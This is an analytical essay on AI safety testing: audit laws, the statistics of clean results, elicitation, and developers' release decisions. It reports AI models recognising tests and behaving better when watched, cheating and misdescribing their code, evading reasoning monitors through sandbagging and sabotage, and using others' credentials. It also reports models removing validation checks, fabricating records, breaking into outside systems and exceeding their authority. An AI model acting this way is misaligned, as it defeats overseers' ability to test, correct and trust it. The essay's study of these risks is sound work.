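Lawmakers are already drawing on the people who run the tests. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set up a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The registry will be of little use without competent auditors, and many of them could gain experience through voluntary testing. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month in favour of standards for independent evaluators, Jefferson Public Radio reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing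 us all. No pressure* (2026).

This experience can help the public only if evaluators are willing to deliver bad news. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member behind both auditing laws, points out that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. An evaluator working under such a contract can learn a lot about testing but also pick up habits that would be wrong for a regulator.

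Governments also have to be able to hire the people they need. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. Three people are too few to draw conclusions about the whole field, but their moves show that AI companies also recruit people with this experience.

### What an evaluator assumes

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) explains how an evaluator expects its work to reduce catastrophic risk. Evaluations would find some dangerous systems before developers release them or give them access to the internet, and they needn't find every one to be worthwhile. Good tests would also let researchers catch a deceptive model during training, change their method and try again. Without such tests, a developer might unknowingly deploy a misaligned system, so its first attempt at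 alignment would have to succeed.

Apollo also thought policymakers might require safety measures or slow AI development if they saw a demonstration that a model can hack better than any human or manipulate users into handing over money. Evaluators who work with several companies could compare them, share methods, and advise regulators with less of a stake in the answer than the companies have.

The same account contains much of the reassurance argument. Apollo thought that audits would make clear to the public that AI is potentially dangerous, but that effective audits might also increase trust in AI and lead more people to use it. It warned that audits could create false confidence and that developers might use them as "fig leaves". It believed that careful communication and better methods would keep these dangers small, and that the overall effect would be strongly positive. But Apollo's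 purpose is auditing, and it gave no evidence about how the public responds to audits.

Apollo listed eight assumptions and wrote that, if they were wrong, it wasn't clear that auditing would be a good use of additional talent and time. Two are about the law, and critics dispute both. Three are about the technology: that ordinary research on current kinds of model can solve alignment, without a sudden jump to systems that fool every test; that researchers make progress on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings; and that developers don't train their models to pass the audits. The other three are that audits stay affordable, that only a handful of organisations can build the most powerful systems, and that developers have a safe environment in which to build a model before anyone audits it.

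The assumption about a safe environment looks weaker than it did in 2023, because many models have since escaped from test environments. If a model can attack outside systems during an evaluation, the evaluation may reveal the danger by causing the harm it was supposed to prevent. Some of the other assumptions matter less for some purposes. For example, slow progress on interpretability would make it harder for evaluators to detect a model that hides its aims, but they could still find out whether a cooperative model can give dangerous information about weapons.

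### Eighteen months

Laws take time to start working. Suppose a governor signs a law whose first duties begin 18 months later. Suppose also that AI models can complete longer tasks over time, and that the length of those tasks, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. Task length would double four and a half times, growing about 23-fold, before any company had to comply. If a model could do half an hour of programming work on the day of the signing, its successor could do more than 11 hours of it when the duties began.

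Both assumptions, the growth rate and the delay before a law takes effect, matter a lot. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Threefold growth a year would mean about fivefold growth in 18 months. Some laws take effect much sooner. SB 53 did so on 1 January 2026, about three months after it was signed (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Even if task length doubled every four months, it would grow only about 1.7-fold in those three months.

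A 23-fold increase in task length doesn't mean a 23-fold increase in risk. A model could complete a week of bookkeeping without endangering anyone, and a short answer might help someone carry out a poisoning. Danger also depends on who can use the model and what protections are in place. The calculation only shows how different the models may be from those that legislators had in mind when they wrote the law.

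Developing tests in advance can shorten the delay. If legislators won't write a duty until a usable test exists, and the test takes a year to develop, starting from nothing allows three more doublings of task length, an eightfold increase, before the duty is written. But the same growth means that a test that is hard when a law is signed may be trivial when its duties begin, so a law that names a particular test will become outdated. People who can build new tests quickly are probably better preparation than any existing test.

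Some campaigners think there is much less time than this. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, argues that rules to slow AI systems' work on their own successors must be in place within three to six months, or nine at most. When he wrote, Newsom's recommendations had not yet gone before the legislature. His deadline depends on a contested forecast that AI could be doing essentially all of this work as early as the summer of 2027. If he is right, existing tests could still inform the first rules, but a test that takes another year to develop would come too late for them.

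### Evidence without a duty to act

A government could have early warnings, good evidence and trained evaluators and still do nothing. Critics of the preparation argument conclude that evidence doesn't prepare society unless someone has a duty to act on it. Apollo comes close to agreeing. It wrote that audits have little point if the auditors' recommendations don't lead to interventions that improve safety.

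Defenders reply that duties are hard to write without tests. A law that says "do not release a dangerous model" leaves companies and courts to argue about what "dangerous" means. To enforce it, officials need a threshold, a way to tell whether a model has reached it, and a rule for unclear results. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding predecessor of SB 53, and called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Broadband Breakfast attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. Better evidence about capabilities might not have changed his decision, but it would have made it harder to justify the veto by calling for empirical analysis.

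The reply is correct about some duties and not others. A government can require companies to protect their models from theft, report serious incidents or maintain a way to shut a model down without testing whether the model knows how to make a weapon. The plan Wiblin supports would let California cap the computing power a company uses to have AI do AI research, and enforcing the cap would mean measuring computing power rather than dangerous abilities. Duties like these can also have technical problems. Critics called SB 1047's shutdown requirement infeasible, for example, but a virology test would not have resolved that objection.

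An if-then rule imposes a duty only on developers whose models have a particular dangerous ability, so it can't work until somebody knows how to test for that ability. A legislature willing to restrict every large developer could do a good deal without evaluators, but people who doubt that AI is dangerous now are most likely to accept if-then rules.

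## What does a clean test result show?

A clean result, in which testers look for a dangerous ability or behaviour and don't find it, may mean that the model is harmless or that they didn't look well enough. If a model breaks into a practice network, testers know it can, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with the instructions, tools and number of attempts they gave it. This uncertainty matters because under if-then rules, a developer whose model passes the tests doesn't have to do anything extra.

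### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous and that a test never gives a false alarm (all figures in this example are invented). A model then has a 10% chance of being dangerous before the test and a 100% chance if the test flags it. If the test doesn't flag it, the chance depends on the test's power, which is the share of dangerous models it catches.

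| Power of the test | Dangerous models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 980 | about 8% |
| 60% | 40 | 940 | about 4% |
| 95% | 5 | 905 | about 0.6% |

In general, if the chance beforehand is p and the power is d, the chance after a clean result is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). A clean result from the strongest test lowers the chance a lot, but one from the weakest barely changes it. Someone who reads only that a model passed can't tell which row of the table applies.

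Running more tests helps less when they miss the same dangerous models. If a developer adds a second test that also catches 60% of dangerous models, and its misses are independent of the first test's, the risk after two clean results falls from about 4% to under 2%. The risk stays at about 4% if both tests miss exactly the same models. Tests that one team runs on one version of a model, with one set of tools, probably share many of their misses. A long list of clean results in a system card may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence of safety than a single clean result.

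A positive result is also weaker evidence if the test can give false alarms. If the test with 60% power also flagged 10% of the safe models, it would flag 60 dangerous models and 90 safe ones, so a flagged model would have only a 40% chance of being dangerous. The virology quizzes described earlier have this problem. A positive result is close to proof only when the model has done the dangerous thing or something very similar.

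### Weak elicitation

How much a test can detect depends heavily on elicitation, meaning how well testers draw out what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a benchmark that asks models to exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. Without retraining the model, other researchers then gave it better scaffolding (the tools and instructions around a model), and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. A developer who had treated the first score as a ceiling would have greatly underestimated the model.

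Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a better method would have revealed more. This matters less for misuse, where testers need to find only what criminals could get the model to do. Testers can also have advantages that criminals lack, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or the ability to train it further on the dangerous task. They lose those advantages if someone steals the model or if the developer lets anyone download it. Even if testers keep these advantages, a government with a large budget and its own specialists might outdo them.

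Developers have adopted some of these methods. Anthropic generally gives its weapons testers a version of the model without refusals, which makes a clean result on misuse more informative than it was. But in 2025 developers' own tests still seemed to miss much of what their models could do. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for an earlier model, Sonnet 3.6. METR had already obtained 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6 on the same part. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models, although Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Real users can usually try again, so the second score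 is probably closer to what the model can do for them.

### Stand-ins, small studies and missing scenarios

Using safer tasks in place of dangerous ones can also lower a test's power. *Declare and Justify*, also by Barnett and Thiergart, explains that failure on a safer task is reassuring only if a model that can't do that task also can't do the dangerous one. Suppose a model fails a test of whether it can write new hacking tools. It might still get into a company's network by talking an employee into giving up a password. The test result would be accurate, but anyone who concluded from it that the model couldn't break in would be wrong.

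Studies with human volunteers come closer to answering the real question, which is how much a model adds to what people can already do with a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviewed these studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and criticised them for small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods. Small studies are especially likely to miss a real effect. If 10% of novices could complete a task unaided and 30% could complete it with a model's help (invented figures again), a study with 20 people in each group would usually fail to find a statistically significant difference, even though the model had tripled the success rate. To detect the difference 95% of the time, the standard that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, researchers would need roughly 100 people in each group.

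They also recommend that researchers who find no significant difference run a further analysis to show that any effect is too small to matter. That is a stronger claim than "we found no effect", because a small enough study can usually report no effect even when there is one.

Safety tests check only for dangers that testers thought to look for. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly didn't reveal that GPT-4o had become so sycophantic that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Barnett and Thiergart expect this problem to get worse, because models learn from far more varied data than any person could read and may find ways to cause harm that no expert has considered.

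One remedy is to search for failures without a fixed list of tests. OpenAI does this by giving auditing agents a lot of computing power. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these agents have found models that used other people's credentials to complete tasks, removed validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. Such a search can find dangers that nobody had written a test for, but it can't show that none are left.

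### Strong scores and reassuring verdicts

In 2025 a critic reviewed the test results that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published and found that the results mostly didn't support the companies' claims about safety. Often the companies didn't explain why their models were safe despite their high scores.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In four biology tests, its model o3 scored close to the maximum on one and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why these scores put o3 below the threshold, or what score would have put it above. Google DeepMind supported its claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous weapons capabilities with results from six multiple-choice tests, but didn't compare them with human performance. Anthropic judged that Claude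 Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities and that the smaller Sonnet 4 did not, but it didn't say what the thresholds on most of its tests meant.

The critic found similar gaps in the hacking results. OpenAI ruled out dangerous abilities partly because its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges. It hadn't said what score would be high enough, and one of its systems had solved 70% of those challenges without internet access. The critic accepted that Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest its claim was right. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and hacking risks but didn't publish the results.

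If no score would have led a company to call its model dangerous, the test has no power, as defined in the table above, even if it measures the model accurately. One reader of the criticism replied that high thresholds may still be justified, because most tests don't require a model to remember much or to learn as it works. A model can therefore match experts on a test and be much less useful than an expert in practice. That is a reasonable argument, but the companies needed to make it themselves, in enough detail for outsiders to check.

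A clean result can also mean different things depending on whether testers examined the model before or after the developer added safeguards. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested four models on chemistry questions that were mild enough not to trigger refusals, then turned the questions into requests that someone building a weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but answered only 45% of the questions correctly. Somebody who got round the refusals would therefore gain more from o1 than from Gemini, although both rarely complied with dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues found that most companies reported only one of the two kinds of test, though OpenAI had reported both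 for o1.

Some reporting had improved by 2026. The card for Mythos 5.1 explained its rating scale and its cut-off for virology scores. It also covered what the model could do when it didn't refuse requests, and the safeguards on the released version. This addresses much of the 2025 criticism, but only for one company and one kind of risk. Conrad Stosz, who chairs a group of AI evaluators, told NPR in the autumn of 2026 that across the industry, "transparency is quite poor overall right now". Evaluators still have no common standard for what their reports should include.

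Outsiders are also starting to examine the tests themselves. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). If the review succeeds, it should give readers some idea of how well those tests detect such behavior, which readers have had to guess until now.

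### Models that recognise a test

By 2025, researchers had measured evaluation awareness in several ways. Apollo Research found that in up to a third of runs in its tests for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about whether it was being evaluated. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicions that it was being tested more often as training progressed, with the rate rising from 20% to 80%.

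In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), including two co-authors from the UK's AI Security Institute, collected these results and ran a larger comparison. They gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use and asked which came from tests. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. This shows that models can tell tests from real use when asked, but not how often they consider whether they are being tested unprompted. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

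A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six openly available models and found in each an internal signal that separated test questions from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that the model suspected a test. The signal's strength was almost useless for predicting which answers would mention a test. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal in four of the models, those models mentioned tests more often. An evaluator who searches a model's written reasoning for words like "test" will therefore miss some of this awareness, and perhaps most of it.

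Some evaluators have concluded that their own results were not good enough to use. In a case that Heidari and colleagues mention, the outside evaluator Apollo Research declined to assess whether Anthropic's Claude 4.6 was misaligned, because the model so often said it suspected it was being tested. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish, alongside each test's results, a measure of how easily it can be recognised as a test.

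OpenAI found one case in which models behaved worse when they recognised a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings during long tasks, in a safety test and in comparable records of real use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. Their output expressed suspicion of a test in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases and 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

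The results apparently depended on what the models guessed the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they treated a genuine warning as a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models that they were being tested, the results did not change significantly, but naming the right or wrong aim moved them a good deal in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample. Still, when a model recognises a test, the result can make it look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

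A newer model gives a more worrying example. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts. With one added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. (The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.)

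Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on the whole benchmark, against about 30% for the next best model. A closer reading of the few cases that the automatic graders had marked as cheating showed that the model had cheated and then misdescribed its own code. These cases had at first looked like grading errors, and the low rate had looked like real progress. The model also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so much of its apparent honesty may have come from recognising traps.

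cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which uses readings of the model's internal states to judge whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. By this measure, awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts from the automated behavioural audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model on the same kind of audit when it was launched. According to cheema, the card offers little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers know the audit is less trustworthy but not whether to adjust the score up or down.

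Evaluation awareness does the most harm to tests for models that would deliberately hide something. Suppose that, of the 100 dangerous models in the earlier example, 90 are clumsy and 10 conceal their behaviour whenever they recognise a test. A test that catches 95% of the clumsy models and none of the concealers has an overall power of about 86%. Of the 14 or 15 dangerous models that pass, 10 are concealers. The test has greatly reduced the overall risk, but concealers make up more than two-thirds of the dangerous models that remain, and running the same test again won't find them.

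### What has changed since 2024

Barnett and Thiergart limited their strongest claims to methods that judge a model by its observed behaviour. Researchers now also examine models' internals, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.2, which offers some protection when a model recognises a test but its output doesn't show it. Outside evaluators generally can't do this with the most capable commercial models because developers don't give them the access.

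Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, partly overcomes another of the limits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and use as one of the company's three main approaches, alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing. Monitoring works for common behaviour that does limited harm, such as ignoring a warning, but it is much less useful for a rare catastrophe, because the catastrophe might be the first informative observation.

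Forecasting has improved less. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the milder abilities meant to give early warning may not appear first, because a single improvement in training could produce them and the dangerous ones together. The Fable 5.2 result shows how quickly a finding can become outdated. Four days before publishing it, peralice had posted evidence that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously being tested. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting how much a new model would help a malicious user from its scores on cheap benchmarks, using human studies of older models to calibrate the prediction. That could save time between full studies. But it assumes that the relationship between benchmark scores and real danger stays the same from one model to the next, which would not hold if there were a sudden jump in ability.

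### Safety scores that rise with ability

A safety score can improve for reasons that have little to do with safety. In 2024 Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate with a model's general ability, which lets a company present ordinary progress as progress on safety. A test of truthfulness, for example, might mostly measure how many facts a model knows, so a more knowledgeable model would appear more honest even if it was just as willing to deceive people. Users might get fewer false answers, but the same general ability could also make the model more useful to a criminal.

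In 2025, Ren and colleagues released MASK, a benchmark that tries to separate honesty from accuracy. It addresses the link they had found between safety scores and general ability, which Vaccaro and colleagues still treated as an open problem in January 2026. MASK does not address evaluation awareness, since Heidari and colleagues could tell its questions apart from ordinary conversations by looking inside the models.

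Other work has found weaknesses in benchmarks of all kinds. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys 373 studies, one of which examined 60 widely used benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the top models scored so close together that small differences between them meant little. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Another study reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Ulurmak and Kurban stress that saturation doesn't make a benchmark invalid. But if a new model beats the record on a saturated safety benchmark by a point or two, the difference may be due to chance.

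### Clean results worth having

Some clean results are informative because some dangers would be hard to miss. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't cheat on their tasks to pursue any very long-term goal. They do cheat, but apparently to finish the immediate task.

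One reason to believe this is that testers catch models cheating so often. A model that fabricates records and leaves the evidence in its code seems unlikely to be able to hide a long-term plan from every tester in every setting. The clean result for long-term scheming also comes from many testers, methods and situations, so it is less likely that they all missed the same thing. However, this reasoning gets weaker as models get better at recognising traps, and Fable 5.2's cheating was already harder to spot than earlier models'. Mallen himself warned that it is very difficult to design tests whose results apply much beyond their specific settings. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

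Imperfect tests can also help compare models. OpenAI uses fixed sets of tasks to compare models and notice when a new one has got worse, even though models may reason about how they will be graded. This works as long as the models recognise the test about equally often and react to it in the same way. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 reacted very differently to the same added line, so comparing them could mislead.

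Evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute generally don't claim that their tests prove safety. Stosz told NPR that test results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models, but it is hard to say at any given time whether they are sufficient. Barnett and Thiergart criticize the tests but think they can mark the latest point at which somebody has to act.

A general disclaimer of this kind doesn't help readers much, because it applies equally to a test with 20% power and one with 95%. A list of what the evaluator couldn't examine is more useful. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms on which a team from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions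 it couldn't assess, so readers will know what a clean result doesn't cover. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

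## Have test results changed what AI developers do?

If tests prepare society for risk, a worrying result should change what the developer does next. The developer can add safeguards, such as a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, and still release the model on time. It can also delay the model, limit who may use it, or cancel it. Safeguards usually cost much less than these other steps, so adding them is weaker evidence of what a developer would give up because of a test.

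Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made at least five decisions that followed closely on test results.

| Model | Date | What the tests suggested | Who ran them | Safeguards | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Might help novices make known weapons | Mainly Anthropic | Stricter protections against weapons misuse | Went ahead |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | Might help novices make known biological weapons | Mainly OpenAI | Extra biology protections | Went ahead |
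| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Might be "High" in cyber | Mainly OpenAI | Extra cyber protections | Went ahead |
| GPT-6 Astra | August–September 2026 | Could break into well-protected software unaided | Mainly OpenAI | Stronger refusals, monitoring and security | Delayed by weeks, with advanced cyber abilities restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | More deceptive than its predecessor, and exceeded its authority | OpenAI | More training planned | Cancelled |

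### "High" in biology, then in cyber

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for several kinds of danger. In biology, High concerns a novice trying to make a known pathogen, and Critical concerns an expert trying to make a new one. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that in June 2025, as OpenAI's models approached High in biology, the company described the safeguards, outside expertise and security it was preparing. The next month, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and operate software for a user, as High and released it with the extra protections.

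OpenAI acted as a precaution, without proof that ChatGPT Agent had reached the threshold. It did the same for cyberattacks in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes stronger cyber safeguards at each launch since then. Both cases are fair examples of an if-then commitment working as intended, but the action each required was one the company could take while selling the model.

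Government testing also led OpenAI to change ChatGPT Agent's protections. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security vulnerabilities in it and built an attack that got past the protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day, and a company has little reason to resist hearing about flaws it can fix that quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week since May, using tools that the public doesn't have.

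### Astra reaches "Critical"

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, was Critical in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal.

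By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. The most direct evidence came from an exercise that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes. The company's experts gave the model the source code of a widely used browser, told it to find and exploit unknown flaws, and supervised only for safety, without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

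Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of software attacks, was weaker evidence because in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different known flaw it recalled. OpenAI built a second version of the benchmark from 20 recent flaws that Astra could not have seen in training, and the model discovered two previously unknown flaws while working on it.

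Responding to these results took more than adding a filter. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

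OpenAI cited both the tests and the Hugging Face incident in July as reasons for slowing down. In that incident, its agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, and OpenAI began restricting its research systems immediately afterwards. The pause on non-compliant Astra work is the easiest step to credit to the tests, because OpenAI announced it together with the test result. It is harder to say how much of the two-week training pause would have happened without the break-in.

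OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing it. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the standard version refuses more advanced cyber tasks, including writing code that demonstrates an attack. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend access to people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned customers its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

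The highest threshold in OpenAI's framework delayed Astra by weeks and changed who could use some of its abilities, but most customers still got the model. The framework allows such a release if the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that they did. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did.

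However, OpenAI also found that Astra had more control than Sol over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes complete acts of sabotage, without being caught. Those monitors read the model's reasoning, and a similar system is one of the safeguards on the released version. OpenAI replied that testers had told the model to evade monitoring in most of these cases, and that Astra broke fewer rules than Sol overall. The reply is sensible, but a more cautious company could have delayed the release because of the finding.

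OpenAI has become clearer about which scores would worry it, a point on which its 2025 tests were criticized. It now gives provisional cut-offs for its Critical threshold in biology. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, the cut-off is 0.60 and Astra's best score was 0.40. On a test of predicting which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, the cut-off is 0.75 and Astra's best score was 0.45. OpenAI chose both cut-offs after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. But the tests were new, and OpenAI published the cut-offs in the same document as the scores, so nobody outside the company could have held it to them beforehand.

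### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

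GPT-6.1 Astra was better in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* mentions progress on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. A company that cared only about capability might have released the model for that reason. OpenAI cancelled the release on the eve of its developer conference, the same day its rival Anthropic launched a new model.

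This is the best evidence so far that an alignment evaluation can stop a release, but the company had other reasons for caution. It had recently disclosed that its agents had accessed government systems without permission, and training of its most advanced models was paused after an agent got past internet restrictions. A model that misreports its own work is also a bad product, since customers who notice will stop trusting it with long tasks. Safety and commercial interest may both have favored caution in this case. They would conflict if a model served every customer well but could help one of them build a weapon.

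OpenAI kept everything already on sale available, including GPT-6 Astra. The next day, it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, to that model's system card. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI will keep the cancelled model's base and train it further for use in later models.

OpenAI's published thresholds had less effect on releases than one might expect. The company released Astra with restrictions a few weeks after it reached Critical. A judgement about honesty and obedience, not a capability threshold, stopped the release of GPT-6.1. This is good news if you think companies respond sensibly to whatever their tests find, but it makes their decisions hard to predict from their published policies. An outsider who had read how Astra passed could not easily have worked out that its successor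 would fail.

### What Anthropic hoped its thresholds would do

Anthropic has given the fullest account of how a developer expected tests to change its own behaviour and other people's. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to what a model could do. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, expecting to define them when it understood more capable models better.

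Anthropic published the third version of its policy on 24 February 2026 and explained what it had originally wanted the policy to achieve. It had hoped the policy would force it to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, and that other companies would copy the policy. When a model crossed an important threshold, Anthropic would apply the safeguards itself and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to require them too. It expected some later safeguards to be too hard for one company to achieve, but hoped that by then the world would clearly see the danger and governments would help.

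The hopes that Anthropic would build safeguards and that others would imitate its policy largely came true. Anthropic built classifiers that screen users' questions and the model's answers, and in May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's original policy, and some companies later added biology classifiers. California, New York and the European Union began to require frameworks of this general kind.

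Karnofsky, who led the redesign, says that to make a model hard to trick, the company's engineers have to build filters into every product, keep them cheap, deal with customers whose harmless questions get blocked, decide who gets exemptions, and persuade partners who sell the model to run the same filters. Many of the people involved have other priorities and their own opinions about what is dangerous, and he thinks the policy made them cooperate when they otherwise would not have. But he is unsure whether stopping this one kind of misuse was worth so much effort, and he thinks the policy had mixed effects on protecting models from theft.

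Anthropic hoped the thresholds would create wider consensus about risk, but wrote that in practice they mostly did not. Models clearly approached the thresholds, but tests could not establish whether they had passed them, a situation Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity". The company could add safeguards in response, but its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking the rest of the industry to do the same.

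Anthropic's main example was biology, where its models' success on quick tests had left the level of risk unclear. It therefore supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models came out before such studies finished. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

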